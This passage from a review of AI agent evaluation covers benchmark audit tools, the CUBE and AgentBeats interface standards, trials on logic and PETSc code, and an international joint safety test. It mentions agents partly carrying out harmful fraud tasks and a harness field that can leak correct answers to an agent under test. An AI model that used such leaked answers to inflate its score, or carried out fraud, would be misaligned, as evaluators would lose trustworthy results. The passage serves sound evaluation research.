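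A direct comparison of audit tools would not be expensive. A²E and AuditKIT can rescore stored runs without rerunning the agents, and HarnessAudit keeps the evidence it needs for a new judgement. Researchers could take a few hundred multi-agent runs, add known violations, and give every tool the same traces and permissions. They could then count how many of these violations each tool found, as others have done for the benchmark faults found by ABA and BenchGuard.

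### Why different risks need different checks

Some of the variety is useful. HarnessAudit found more resource-access violations in finance and office tasks, more information-flow violations in shopping and daily-life tasks, and more trouble with tool use in software tasks. A bank might also want AuditKIT's check for outdated documents. That check wouldn't help a team find out why its agents call each other in an endless loop, and the team would learn more from MAESTRO's graph of calls than from a list of permissions.

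After reviewing 373 studies of language models in *EvalSafetyGap*, Ulurmak and Kurban (2026) argue that researchers should report ability, robust behaviour and a developer's openness about safety separately, because a single safety score doesn't show which of them the evidence supports. Their review concerns models more than agent teams, but the same problem arises in the passport example, where an overall score of 0.70 could describe a team that booked the room but leaked a passport number, or one that leaked nothing but left part of the work undone.

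Different checks can still use the same records. For example, HarnessAudit and AuditKIT could look for different faults in the same messages, tool calls and permissions. A common overall score would be harder to justify, because it requires agreement on how to weigh task completion against safety, such as a completed booking against a leaked passport number, and a hospital and a travel company could reasonably choose differently. HarnessAudit multiplies the two, AgentAudit averages them and applies a cap, and AuditKIT keeps them separate.

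## Proposals for a common interface between agents and benchmarks

Benchmarks and evaluation platforms could share a standard way to start a task and read its result, even if their developers disagree about which tasks are worth testing. The main argument for a standard is that developers would need fewer adapters. Connecting each of 300 benchmarks separately to each of 5 platforms takes 300 × 5 = 1,500 adapters. If every benchmark and platform adopts one standard, each needs one adapter, for a total of 305.

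The calculation assumes that somebody wants all 1,500 pairs. Suppose a wrapper that suits every platform takes three times as long to write as an adapter for one platform. The 300 wrappers then take as much work as 900 adapters, still well below 1,500. But if each benchmark is needed on only two platforms, 600 adapters are enough, and the standard adds more work than it saves.

Some adapters are also harder to write than others, and WebArena takes more work to connect than SWE-bench. A standard doesn't remove this work, but it lets one team do it for everyone. It can also create work for benchmark authors. The software for CUBE, one of the proposed standards, requires Python 3.12 or later, according to *cube standard* from the AI Alliance, the association of companies and research groups that hosts the code. Authors of older benchmarks may therefore have to update them or run them in a separate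 process.

Benchmarks may also use different versions of a standard. If half of the 300 benchmarks use version 1 and the other half version 2, each platform needs two connectors, which only raises the total from 305 to 310. Moving the older half to version 2 takes more work, because somebody has to revise and retest 150 wrappers. CUBE builds on MCP, which dropped sessions in July 2026, four months after the CUBE paper appeared.

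### CUBE's four layers

Lacoste and colleagues proposed CUBE (Common Unified Benchmark Environments) in March 2026. It combines MCP with Gym, an older interface from reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning trains a model by having it practise tasks and adjusting it according to a numerical reward. In Gym, a program resets an environment, then takes one step at a time and receives an observation and a reward after each.

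CUBE's task layer defines how an agent acts on one task and how a harness scores it. The benchmark layer lists the tasks, starts them and manages anything they share, such as WebArena's websites. The package layer covers installation. The benchmark's author declares what it needs, such as a container or virtual machine, and whoever runs it chooses whether to provide this on a laptop, a cloud service or a computing cluster. The registry layer is a public catalogue that lists each benchmark's licence, hardware needs and number of tasks, with a pointer to the package that contains its code.

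To support CUBE, a benchmark's developer writes one Python class, whose functions CUBE's software also makes available over a network. A platform can therefore load the benchmark into its own program, which saves time in training, or run it on another machine.

If the trip to Vienna were a task in a CUBE benchmark, a run would use the following calls. The harness makes most of them, and the agents make the two that begin with `tools`.

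| Stage | Call | Effect in the trip example |
|---|---|---|
| Set up | `benchmark.start` | Starts the simulated airline and hotel databases and selects the booking tools |
| List | `cube/tasks` | Returns the available tasks, including the trip to Vienna |
| Start | `cube/spawn` | Starts the Vienna task and returns a web address for it |
| Find tools | `tools/list` | Returns the search and booking tools with their arguments |
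| Act | `tools/call` | Books a room |
| Evaluate | `cube/evaluate` | Returns the reward and whether the task has ended |
| Close | `cube/close` | Cleans up after this task |
| Shut down | `cube/shutdown` | Stops all tasks that are still running |

Each task has its own web address, so a platform can run several trips at once. `cube/spawn` also accepts a seed, which fixes anything random in the task. If the benchmark generated hotel prices at random, two teams could use the same seed to get the same prices.

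Gym's usual step call makes the agent wait for each result, so it can do nothing else during a three-second flight search. MCP tool calls don't have to block, so the agent could look for hotels while the flight search runs. CUBE supports both methods. An agent can call tools through MCP and leave the scoring to the harness, or the harness can use `cube/step`, which carries out an action and returns the reward immediately.

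A harness that passes the complete result of `cube/step` to the booker could give it the correct answer. The call returns an `info` field along with the reward, and CUBE lets benchmark authors use a field of that name for confidential material, such as the correct answer or the evaluator's code, so that a model judge can work out why a run failed. A separate CUBE call returns confidential material only to the harness and is the safer choice for an evaluation.

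CUBE requires every benchmark to include default tools, which would help with benchmarks such as GAIA that leave the choice of tools to the user. Researchers can replace the defaults when they start the benchmark and can publish their selection as a setting.

### A scripted agent that must earn full marks

Every CUBE package must include a few debug tasks and a scripted agent that solves them without a language model. An automatic test runs this agent through each task and checks that the reward reaches 1.0.

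For the trip, the script would book known flights and a known room. If the hotel database failed to start, or the evaluator looked for the reservation in the wrong place, the reward would stay below 1.0 and the author would know the benchmark was at fault. A zero from a language model would be harder to interpret, because the model might have booked the wrong hotel. The test also needs no model calls, so authors can repeat it after every change to the code.

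The script can't show that the task is fair, since the same person usually writes both the script and the evaluator. In the Terminal-Bench 2 task that requires a connection at an unstated file path, a script by the task's author would use that path and get full marks. An evaluator that gave every run a reward of 1.0 would also pass. Authors could catch the second fault by adding a script that books the wrong week and has to score zero, but CUBE doesn't require one.

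Further tests check whether resetting a task twice leaves it in the same state, whether simultaneous tasks interfere with each other, and whether the benchmark stays within its declared limits, such as memory. Benchmarks that pass get a badge in the registry. The interference test would be hard for WebArena to pass, because its tasks can affect each other through the shared websites. Lacoste and colleagues describe tasks that share websites but keep separate states. Whoever writes the wrapper has to create that separation, and a common name for the reset call doesn't reduce that work.

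### How a benchmark becomes a judging agent

CUBE standardises the benchmark but lets each platform decide how to connect the agent to it. AgentBeats, a project of the research centre Berkeley RDI, standardises that connection. It turns the benchmark into a judging agent, which contains the environment, sends out tasks over A2A, collects the results and calculates the scores. The agent under test needs only an A2A interface, and it can reach tools through MCP. The judging agent can be an ordinary program with fixed scoring rules.

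AgentBeats argues that most benchmarks test a model in a fixed harness and cannot test a team of agents or an agent with a different control flow. It adds that an agent adapted for a benchmark may behave differently from the version customers use. AgentBeats' documentation claims that its results directly reflect performance in real use, but this goes too far because the agent still works with the benchmark's simulated customers and tools, even if nobody has altered its prompts or memory.

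According to the AgentBeats tutorial, a benchmark's author must package the judging agent as a container, register it on the AgentBeats website and create a public GitHub repository for its leaderboard. To test an agent, a developer fills in a short file with the identifiers of the judging agent and the agent under test, and settings such as the number of tasks. Uploading this file to the repository starts the run on GitHub's machines. GitHub then turns the judging agent's results into a data file, which appears on the leaderboard once the benchmark's author approves it.

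This makes runs easy to repeat, but the tutorial's ready-made leaderboard can overstate an agent's performance. It shows the pass rate from each agent's best run, but counts the tasks from all of that agent's runs. The tutorial's example run has three tasks. An agent with a 50 percent chance of passing each task would have a one in eight chance of passing all three in a single run, but a 49 percent chance of at least one perfect run in five (1 − (7/8)⁵). The leaderboard could then show a pass rate of 100 percent over 15 tasks. Authors can replace the leaderboard's query with one that averages the runs, and they can refuse submissions.

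### The trial on logical reasoning

*Agentified Assessment of Logical Reasoning Agents* tests the design on FOLIO, a set of logic questions in ordinary language. The tested agent reads premises and a conclusion, then decides whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. The judging agent sends each question over A2A, enforces time limits and retries, and extracts the answer with a fixed rule. If there is no usable answer, it records whether the tested agent ran out of time, crashed or replied in an unreadable form.

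The trial compared two agents, both on Gemini 2.5 Flash. One reasoned step by step in text. The other translated each question into a program for a logic solver, ran it, and had up to three attempts to repair errors. The text agent answered 150 of the 203 questions correctly (73.9 percent), and the solver agent answered 176 (86.7 percent). Of the 26 additional correct answers, 20 came from questions where the conclusion was false.

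Some of the test questions had not been fully checked. Before the trial, the researchers used a theorem prover to check whether FOLIO's formal version of each question led to the published answer. It did for 154 questions, and for another 10 after language models repaired the formal text. The test also included the remaining 39, which still needed manual review and outnumbered the 26 questions separating the two agents. Many of the published answers to these 39 may still be right, because the fault can lie in the formal text, which the agents never saw. A later version, *Agentified Benchmarking for Logical Reasoning Agents*, uses a fully reviewed set of questions.

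The researchers' main claim is that an agent with an A2A interface can work with many judging agents without further changes. Their trial doesn't test this, because they wrote both agents themselves and used only one benchmark. They also didn't run the same agents with a conventional script for comparison, so the trial doesn't show whether A2A affects the scores or how much work it saves.

### The trial on PETSc code

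*An Agentic Evaluation Framework for AI-Generated Scientific Code in PETSc* (Zhang, Smith and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to a much harder kind of test. PETSc is a library of more than 6,000 functions for solving equations on large computers. The judging agent describes a problem over A2A, and the agent under test returns program files written in C. The judging agent then compiles the program with one MCP tool and runs it with another.

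Fourteen evaluators examine each program. Four are gates, which check that it compiles, runs to the end, handles memory safely and follows basic PETSc patterns. A program that fails any gate scores zero. The other ten rate numerical accuracy, speed and quality, and six of those ten use a language model. Zhang and colleagues combine the results into a score from 0 to 100, in which correctness has the largest weight, 35 percent.

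Agents based on three different models each attempted six problems three times, for 54 attempts in total. Of these, 25 scored zero and 13 scored above 80.

| | Average over three runs | Attempts that passed all gates | Score in the run used to compare judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 12 of 18 | 42.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 38.9 | 9 of 18 | 45.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 32.6 | 8 of 18 | 56.4 |

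Every program that failed a gate either didn't compile or didn't run. None of the models solved the hardest problem, a simulation of fluid flow. Many of the programs that ran handled errors in a way that PETSc's developers replaced in 2022. A test that checked only the numerical result would have missed this.

GPT-5.2 rated the quality of all the programs, including its own. To check whether this mattered, Zhang and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 also rate the programs from one run. The two models' scores for the 12 programs that had passed the gates differed by 1.1 points on average and 4.5 at most. Changing the judge therefore made little difference, at least between these two models.

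The table's last column, from the same check, shows much greater variation between runs. GPT-5.2 came first in that run by more than 10 points, although its three-run average was the lowest. Three runs of six problems are too few to rank these models. A common protocol makes tests easier to repeat, but repeating them still costs money.

The trial also depended on a setting that A2A doesn't cover, the maximum length of an answer. The model interface's default limit of 4,096 tokens per answer cut off the longest programs and made them useless, so Zhang and colleagues raised it to 32,000. A developer who connected a new agent over A2A and kept the default would see failures unrelated to the model's knowledge of PETSc.

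The agents under test had no access to the compiler. They answered once and never saw an error message, so the trial measured what a model can write at the first attempt. Zhang and colleagues suggest that agents able to read the errors and correct their programs might do better. They could test such agents with the same judging agent, which is an advantage of separating the judge from the agents under test. As in the logic trial, though, the researchers supplied both.

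The two trials also show that an A2A interface does not standardise the content of agents' replies. The logic test requires one of three labels, which the text agent has to write on its last line. The PETSc test requires source files, the name of the main file, any dependencies and the arguments for running the program. Both replies can be sent as A2A messages, but an agent built for the first test would not produce what the second one needs. A general-purpose agent may be able to switch between these formats by following written instructions, but developers of more specialised agents still have some work to do for each new benchmark.

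*AgentBeats* (Liu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) provides larger-scale evidence from a five-month open competition, in which participants built 298 judging agents in 12 categories and 467 agents to be tested. This is good evidence that many independent developers can work with the protocol, but weaker evidence that agents move easily between benchmarks, because that depends on how many of the 467 took tests from several judging agents without being modified. The paper also reports a study of coding agents, in which the results agreed with the public record and filled in comparisons it lacked.

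### Harbor, NeMo Gym and OpenEnv

Three other platforms have their own formats for tasks and environments. The comparison below comes from Lacoste and colleagues, who were promoting a competing format and described the platforms as they stood in March 2026.

| | What it standardises | Websites or desktops that several tasks share | Size in March 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harbor | A folder for each task, with instructions, a container and a test script; a trace format | Doesn't manage them | More than 46 adapters |
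| NeMo Gym | The division between harness, environment and model; tool calls in OpenAI's Responses format | No particular limit named | More than 40 environments |
| OpenEnv | Calls to reset an environment, take a step and read its state | The user has to start them separately | More than 30 environments |

Harbor grew out of Terminal-Bench and runs complete coding agents such as Claude Code. It suits tasks that fit in one container, and adding a task doesn't require learning a new programming interface. Its developers check adapters by comparing results with those from the original benchmark. This usefully complements CUBE's scripted agent, because an adapter might accept the correct solution and still make the task easier or harder for a language model, for example by changing the instructions.

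NVIDIA built NeMo Gym for reinforcement learning, which can involve thousands of simultaneous runs. It separates the harness, environment and model so that a team can add machines for whichever part is slowest. Lacoste and colleagues don't name a type of benchmark that NeMo Gym cannot run. They think it mainly helps organise training, and say that it doesn't offer a portable way to package benchmarks.

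OpenEnv, from Meta and Hugging Face, also supports training, and lets developers share environments through Hugging Face's website. Unlike Harbor's catalogue, it includes WebArena. Users have to set up WebArena's shared websites themselves and enter their addresses in the settings, because OpenEnv doesn't start or stop such services. It also doesn't save and restore virtual machines, which OSWorld has to do between tasks.

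Some of these formats do different jobs and could be used together. A judging agent on AgentBeats could use a CUBE benchmark as its environment, with CUBE starting the hotel database and AgentBeats carrying messages to the agents. Lacoste and colleagues suggest this combination, and seven of them, including Lacoste, also co-wrote the AgentBeats paper. A developer would have to learn two standards and follow two sets of versions, but each benchmark would need only one environment wrapper.

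### What the proposals offer for several agents

A benchmark for a team of agents may need to show each agent different information, decide who acts next and give each agent credit for its own work. Lacoste and colleagues address this in one sentence, writing that several agents can work on the same task while the benchmark coordinates their turns and any changes to the environment.

CUBE's calls contain little that would help the benchmark do this. If the planner, the booker and the checker share a task's address, `tools/list` returns the same tools to all three, so the planner can see the booking tool. A tool call contains the tool's name and arguments but no field for the agent that made it. `cube/evaluate` returns one reward for the whole task, which is enough to find out whether the team booked the trip. A bargaining task with a buyer and a seller would need two rewards, and a benchmark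 author would have to put the second in `info` or some other field. Authors can add an agent's name to every tool's arguments, but two authors may do it differently, and a platform would then need special code for each.

In AgentBeats, the file that describes a run can list several participants, each with a role. The tutorial gives the example of a debate in which one agent argues for a proposition and another against it. The judging agent scores each of them on clarity, relevance, emotional appeal and the order of their arguments, and names a winner. Because the judging agent sends each participant separate messages, it can also control what each one knows and when each one replies. These rules are part of the judging agent's code, so A2A doesn't standardise them.

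This works for a benchmark whose author has defined the roles, but it's less suitable for comparing orchestration frameworks. If a developer enters the three-agent trip system as one participant, the judging agent interacts with a single agent and can't tell which of the three made a mistake. If the developer enters the agents separately, the judging agent has to pass the itinerary from the planner to the booker and decide when the checker acts. LangGraph or CrewAI did this in the original system, so the test would no longer include the framework. AgentBeats describes multi-agent assessment as a built-in feature, but a developer has to choose between testing the whole system and scoring its individual agents.

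Lacoste and colleagues' comparison of platforms has no row for multi-agent support. From their description, Harbor would treat a team like any other complete agent, running it with its own framework intact and evaluating the result with the task's test script. OpenEnv's calls to reset, step and read the state resemble CUBE's and raise the same question of which agent took the step.

### Objections to a single standard

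Lacoste and colleagues discuss several alternatives to a common standard. The simplest is to let platforms compete until one wins. They argue that this is unlikely because platforms already specialise in training, evaluation or particular subjects. Meanwhile, platforms would compete on the number of benchmarks they have connected, and researchers would choose a platform for its catalogue even if another had better software.

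The sizes of the catalogues support part of this reply, since in March 2026 Harbor, NeMo Gym and OpenEnv each covered well under a fifth of the roughly 300 benchmarks. But specialisation is also a reason to doubt that one standard will suit everyone, because training needs speed and evaluation needs careful isolation. Competition can also produce standards. MCP began as one company's proposal and spread because developers found it useful, and CUBE now depends on it. A platform's format could spread in the same way if its owner published it and let others implement it.

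Another alternative is to write converters between the existing formats. Lacoste and colleagues object that converters add maintenance work and new ways to fail, and that somebody would still have to write one for every pair of formats. The second objection is weak, because five platform formats need only 5 × 4 = 20 converters. If each of the 300 benchmarks also has an adapter for one platform, the total is 320, hardly more than the 305 for a single standard.

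Converters have a more serious problem when the target format can't express information in the original. A Harbor task has no place to describe a website that many tasks share, so a converter can't put WebArena into that format without extra services outside it. If the original format scores each agent separately and the target allows only one score, the converter has to discard or combine scores. A common standard avoids this problem only if it can express everything that matters, and CUBE's single reward suggests that CUBE can't yet do so for teams of agents.

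A third proposal is to select a few good benchmarks and ignore the rest. Lacoste and colleagues object that developers would overfit their agents to a small set, and that well-known benchmarks become less representative of real use over time. OpenAI's decision to stop using SWE-bench Verified supports their objections, since leading models had seen some of its problems in training.

Audits of benchmarks are a good argument for being selective about which ones to wrap in a common interface. Auto Benchmark Audit reported major faults in about a quarter of the tasks it examined, and a wrapper doesn't repair them. A group with limited time may learn more from 20 benchmarks it has checked than from 300 it hasn't. A standard is still useful for a small set. Connecting 20 benchmarks to 5 platforms takes 100 adapters if each pair needs its own, but only 25 with a standard, which would also make it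 easier to replace a benchmark that is no longer useful. The best use of an early standard is probably to wrap a modest number of sound benchmarks first.

Lacoste and colleagues also expect disagreement about CUBE's design, since some developers might want fewer layers, no central registry, or Gym without MCP. They accept these concerns as valid but argue that some standard is necessary, even if CUBE isn't the best one. That argument doesn't help a benchmark author choose between CUBE, AgentBeats and Harbor's task folders. For that author, the number of platforms that accept a format matters more than its design.

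### Adoption by late 2026

Platforms gain little from supporting CUBE until it has many benchmarks, and benchmark authors gain little from wrapping their work until platforms support it, so each group has a reason to wait for the other. Lacoste and colleagues planned to recruit platforms and wrap well-known benchmarks at the same time. They aimed to reach critical mass by the end of 2026 but didn't define it as a number.

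Their March table listed 9 benchmarks for CUBE. The AI Alliance's *CUBE wrapping benchmarks once unlocking agentic AI for everyone*, an undated post, lists 10, about 3 percent of the 307 agent benchmarks it counts. It describes the connections to major training and evaluation platforms as still in development. In June 2026, PyPI, the main public store of Python packages, listed 12 CUBE packages. Only four were benchmarks (OSWorld, MiniWoB, WebArena-Verified and WorkArena), and the rest were tools and supporting software.

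All four involve a browser or a desktop, which Harbor's containers handle badly. CUBE's developers have therefore started with some of the hardest cases, and a simple count understates their work. Still, the AI Alliance's *cube-harness*, the CUBE software for running agents, was at the alpha stage in May and carried a warning that its interfaces might change, so a careful benchmark author would have good reason to wait. With less than three months of 2026 left, the number of CUBE benchmarks would have to rise suddenly to reach critical mass by any reasonable definition. The number needed is also growing, since the AI Alliance's post cites forecasts of 500 to 700 agent benchmarks by the end of the year.

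AgentBeats has by far the higher count, with more than 250 benchmarks in the March table and 298 judging agents from the competition. But the two projects count different things. Participants in a competition can submit several judging agents for similar tasks, and these participants were competing for prizes. Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026) gives 15 January as the deadline for the judging agents, so many of them are probably recent and little used. Whether participants maintain them now that the competition is over will be a better measure of adoption than the number submitted.

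The registry for CUBE now accepts results as well as benchmarks. According to the AI Alliance's *cube registry*, new results that pass an automatic check can enter the record without human review, and contributors correct mistakes by adding new records, as in Every Eval Ever. The licence details come from the developers and the AI Alliance hasn't verified them, so a company that wants to use a wrapped benchmark commercially still has to check the original licence.

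## What a shared protocol can and cannot make comparable

Two results in a registry like CUBE's could use the same benchmark, tools and seed and still not belong in one ranking. One might be the score of a model inside a fixed harness, and the other the score of a three-agent team with its own prompts, memory and division of work. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (Zhu et al.) argues that a score supports a claim only once the testers have declared whether they are comparing models or complete agent systems. They must also declare whether they hold everything else about the setup fixed or vary it on purpose.

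### The scores 62 and 58 in four comparisons

These two choices give four classes of comparison. The table shows what the gap between two published scores, such as 62 and 58, could mean in each class.

| Class | System under test | Role of the harness | What 62 and 58 would show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model comparison | A model | The same, or equivalent, for both models | One model did 4 points better in this harness |
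| System comparison | A complete agent system | Part of each system, so it may differ | One system did 4 points better under the same outside rules |
| Model sensitivity | A model | Varied on purpose | One model's score moved 4 points between two harnesses |
| System robustness | A complete agent system | Part of the system, so it stays the same | One system's score moved 4 points between two outside conditions |

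Suppose a trip-booking test compares two systems, and a LangGraph team running on GPT-5-mini scores 62 while a CrewAI team running on Claude Haiku 4.5 scores 58. A travel company could reasonably buy the LangGraph team, but it couldn't credit GPT-5-mini with the 4-point lead, because the teams differ in more than their models. To compare the models, the test would have to run the same LangGraph team with each one, and any difference in score would apply only to that team's prompts and limits.

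The other two classes have no winner because both scores in a test belong to the same model or system. A test of model sensitivity compares GPT-5-mini's score in LangGraph with its score in CrewAI. A test of system robustness compares the LangGraph team's score with a reliable hotel server to its score with a server that often returns errors.

In all four classes, the benchmark's tasks and scoring rules are not part of the system under test. None of these interpretations would be valid if one evaluator checked the hotel database and the other checked only the agents' last message.

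Choosing the right class doesn't make the gap reliable, either. With 100 independent pass-or-fail tasks for each score, the 4-point difference between 62% and 58% has a standard error of about 7 points, since √(0.62 × 0.38 / 100 + 0.58 × 0.42 / 100) is about 0.069. Each score would need about 1,200 tasks before the gap was twice its standard error. Using the same tasks for both scores usually lowers the number of tasks needed, because a hard task tends to pull both scores down.

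### Which instructions belong to the system under test

An agent's prompt can mix the benchmark's rules with the harness's. Zhu and colleagues compare instructions from BFCL, the function-calling benchmark, and the smolagents framework. BFCL's instruction is "You should only return the function calls in your response." The smolagents instruction is "ALWAYS provide a tool call, else you will fail."

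Zhu and colleagues classify BFCL's instruction as part of the task, because it defines which answers the benchmark accepts. The smolagents instruction controls how the agent works. In a model comparison that uses smolagents, every model should receive it. In a system comparison, only the smolagents system has it, and any resulting benefit or harm counts towards that system's score. They point out that the two excerpts don't show that either instruction changes a score, which would take a controlled experiment to establish.

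A report should state how the harness handles memory, including how it presents past actions to the model, what it keeps or summarises, whether anything carries over between tasks, and how failed actions are reported. A model comparison holds all of this fixed, along with the limits on context, storage and retries. In a system comparison, one team of agents may have better memory than another, and any resulting advantage is credited to the team rather than to its underlying model.

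A robustness test allows fewer kinds of changes. Testers can give the system less context or a longer task, since both are outside constraints, but replacing its memory module makes it a different system.

### From one framework to several kinds of claim

In the February 2026 version of the paper, *The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM-Based Agent Evaluation*, Zhu and colleagues took a simpler position, calling a unified framework "not optional, but necessary". They assumed that every agent benchmark aims to measure the model's ability, so they treated any effect of the harness as a distortion to remove.

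The proposal divided each benchmark into instructions, tools and a versioned environment. Saved copies would replace live websites and production databases. All models would run in one open-source framework, such as smolagents, with the same planning, memory and tool handling. A common list of failure types would replace the benchmarks' own lists, which can describe different things. For example, τ-bench has a category for wrong decisions, while AgentBench has one for reaching the task limit. An agent that chose the wrong hotel and then ran out of steps might fit either category.

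The February version also recommended counting a task as passed if at least one of k attempts succeeds, with the same k for every benchmark. A common k would make results easier to compare. But Zhu and colleagues called this measure "robustness-aware", which is hard to defend because an agent that often fails can still score well if it gets several attempts.

The revised paper keeps the common harness for model comparisons but allows complete systems to use their own. Three of its four authors, Zhu, Sun and Su, also worked on UniACE, which keeps the February division into instructions, tools and environments. UniACE is a working tool that applies the original plan to one of the four classes.

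The revised position fits the experimental evidence better, because a single harness for the whole field would have hidden reversals like the one between Haiku and GPT-5-mini in Emde and colleagues' travel results.

### Innovation, deployed agents and tool protocols

Some researchers may fear that a standard will slow innovation by favouring agents that fit the usual design. Zhu and colleagues reply in the February version that a standard should cover only the interfaces that evaluation needs, and that its maintainers should extend it as new designs appear. This reply didn't fit their own proposal very well, since the proposal also standardised the agent's planning and memory. A team with a better memory system would have had to remove it before the test. With separate classes, the team can keep its memory system and enter a system comparison.

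Even a narrow interface can exclude some designs. CUBE, for example, has a single reward per task, which excludes designs where agents need separate scores. Extending the standard would solve this, but results from before and after the extension might not be comparable.

Another objection is that testers should use the agents people actually deploy, such as Claude Code, instead of an artificial reference harness. In February, Zhu and colleagues answered that a controlled test complements real use. Under the four classes, a deployed agent belongs in a system comparison, which is what a customer choosing between finished products needs. A developer who has already built a harness and wants to know which model to put in it learns little from that comparison, because each product combines a model with its own company's prompts and tools.

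If the reference harness differs greatly from the developer's own, the model that performs best in it may not perform best in the developer's product. A sensitivity test with several harnesses would give the developer some idea of that risk, but it would require more runs.

Zhu and colleagues also consider whether MCP already solves the problem. They say it does not specify how researchers judge the agents' behaviour, so two teams could use the same MCP server but different evaluators.

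### Where the framework belongs in a multi-agent test

In a multi-agent system, the framework may be part of the system under test or part of the test conditions, depending on what the evaluator wants to find out. Suppose a company already books trips with a LangGraph system that has three agent roles, and it wants a better model. LangGraph, the roles and the handovers are then conditions, and the company should keep them fixed while it changes the model.

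If the company can put a different model in each role, it is comparing teams rather than single models. Three models and three roles give 3³ = 27 possible teams. Tests that use the same model in every role cover only three of them, and the best team may be one of the other 24, such as one with a strong planner and a cheap checker.

Now suppose the company wants to buy a finished team of agents. The framework, roles and handovers belong to the product, so the benchmark should leave them unchanged. The hotel database, the simulated customer and the limit on tool calls remain part of the benchmark. The limit has to apply to the whole team, because a limit of 20 calls per agent would give a three-agent team 60 calls and a single agent only 20.

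The scheme has no separate row for comparing frameworks, but the travel scores from Emde and colleagues show where such comparisons fit. Comparing models within smolagents is a model comparison. Comparing Haiku's scores across smolagents, LangGraph and LlamaIndex measures how sensitive that model is to the framework. Comparing Haiku in smolagents, at 90.4, with Gemini in LangGraph, at 85.8, is a system comparison, and the gap has no single cause because both the model and the framework differ.

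Agents from outside companies are harder to classify. If the planner uses another company's booking agent over A2A, that agent could be part of the system being tested or part of its environment. It is a fixed part of the environment if a benchmark supplies the same booking agent to every system, but it should count as part of the system if the developer chose it and would replace it if it performed badly. A2A would carry the same messages in both cases, so testers have to state which one applies.

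### A joint test by nine public bodies

Government institutes have tried sharing a test set-up. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, the aim was to align the participants' approaches to evaluating agents. The participants were Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom, all members of what was then the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The Commission announced its part in July 2025. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026) give the full results in *International Joint Testing Exercise*. The tests involved single agents, and the participants were more interested in methods than in ranking models.

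| | Leaks and fraud, led by Singapore | Cybersecurity, led by the United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the tests | Singapore, with extra tests by France and South Korea | The UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia |
| What they shared | 156 tasks and 132 simulated tools per language, a simple harness, two models, two model judges, definitions of pass and fail | Two models, two benchmarks, the Inspect software, a temperature of 0.7, ten attempts per task, 2.5 million tokens per attempt |
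| What differed | Languages, translations and human annotators; France's model and judge prompt; South Korea's models and temperatures | Temperature, token limit, prompts and tools, usually changed one at a time |

Singapore ran the main leak and fraud tests for all nine languages in Moonshot, its evaluation software, but the translations were not fully consistent. A name might change in the task but not in the matching tool, and the tool would then fail. Seah and colleagues found that agents working in Farsi sometimes completed only part of a harmful task because they couldn't operate the translated tools. An agent can therefore look safer in one language because it is less capable in that language.

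The annotators also applied the shared definitions differently. Some chose pass or fail for nearly every run, while others more often decided that they couldn't judge a run. This can noticeably affect a score. The larger model's pass rate in English is 57.1 percent in Canada's analysis and 60 percent in France's. Canada's figure represents 89 of the 156 tasks. Leaving eight unjudged tasks out of the total would raise it to 60.1 percent, although Seah and colleagues don't identify this as the cause of the difference.

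Model judges added more disagreement. Depending on the language, one judge differed from the human annotators on 15 to 36 percent of the tasks and the other on 23 to 41 percent. In one task, a user asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and both judges classified the request as harmless. The French testers also noticed that the shared prompt required the judges to identify each task's risk type, which the testers already knew. They wrote an alternative prompt that dropped this step and added a question about failed tool calls, so their judge no longer had the same instructions as the others.

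### Shared settings in the cybersecurity tests

In the cybersecurity tests, even the shared temperature didn't have the same effect on both models, because their top_p and top_k settings differed. These settings stop a model from choosing very unlikely words, and smaller values narrow the choice further. Model F had a top_p of 0.95 and a top_k of 64, while Model E had a top_p of 1 and no top_k, which left its choice of words unrestricted.

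Model E's success rate fell at temperatures above 0.85, while Model F's changed little. Seah and colleagues think the other two settings may explain this difference. (Their list of key findings swaps the two models, but the detailed results consistently name Model E as the one whose rate fell.) Reporting only the temperature would make the two set-ups look more alike than they were.

The shared environments also had faults. In one task, the instruction named a file `encrypt.txt`, but the real file was `encrypt.py`, and the mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. A keyword search found signs of environment faults in 40 percent of Model F's failed attempts and 13 percent of Model E's. The search is imprecise because a word such as "timeout" can also refer to a delay that the agent caused. Still, the results suggest that testing both models in the same faulty environment doesn't guarantee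 a fair comparison, because one may be better at working around the faults.

Removing a tool had little effect on success, partly because the agents could run Python from the command line and shell commands from Python. But without the Python tool, token use on one benchmark rose 13-fold for Model E and 120-fold for Model F. A comparison based only on completed tasks would have shown almost none of this increase.

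Single attempts were also unreliable. On the Intercode benchmark, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others, and Model E was similarly inconsistent on 39. The uncertainty in the success rates fell over the first five attempts and then levelled off, so five attempts were nearly as informative as ten for these models and tasks.

Seah and colleagues used a statistical model to separate the effects of the different settings in the joint exercise. The choice of benchmark mattered most, and neither the prompt changes nor the missing tools had a significant effect. NIST, the US standards agency, has tried a related method on the results of 22 models and found that it often measures uncertainty more precisely than current techniques.

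The statistical model had terms for the token limit, tools, prompts and temperature, but none for the institute that ran the test. The exercise therefore gives good information about which settings matter, at least for two openly released models. It doesn't measure how closely the UK institute, the EU AI Office and Australia would agree if each ran the same test with the same settings, which is what a shared protocol is supposed to ensure.

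### Guidance from the network and NIST

The network has since renamed itself the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its guide *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (July 2026) makes a distinction similar to Zhu and colleagues'. It advises evaluators always to use the same scoring criteria and graders, but to decide how far to standardise prompts and settings according to the purpose of the test. If the aim is to measure the most a model can do, a prompt that suits another model may give a misleadingly low score.

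Seah and colleagues likewise recommend trying a few settings on sample tasks and choosing the best for each model. Results then depend partly on how much effort the testers put into each model. Two teams could follow the same advice and get different scores because one tried three prompts and the other fifty.

To keep this tuning from inflating the results, NAAIMES suggests using 70 to 80 percent of the tasks for tuning and reserving the rest for the final score. This works better for large benchmarks than for small ones. Intercode has 79 tasks, so only 16 to 24 would remain for the final score. A 60 percent pass rate on 20 tasks has a standard error of about 11 points, too large for most comparisons between models. NAAIMES describes the percentages as a rule of thumb and says the absolute number of tasks usually matters more.

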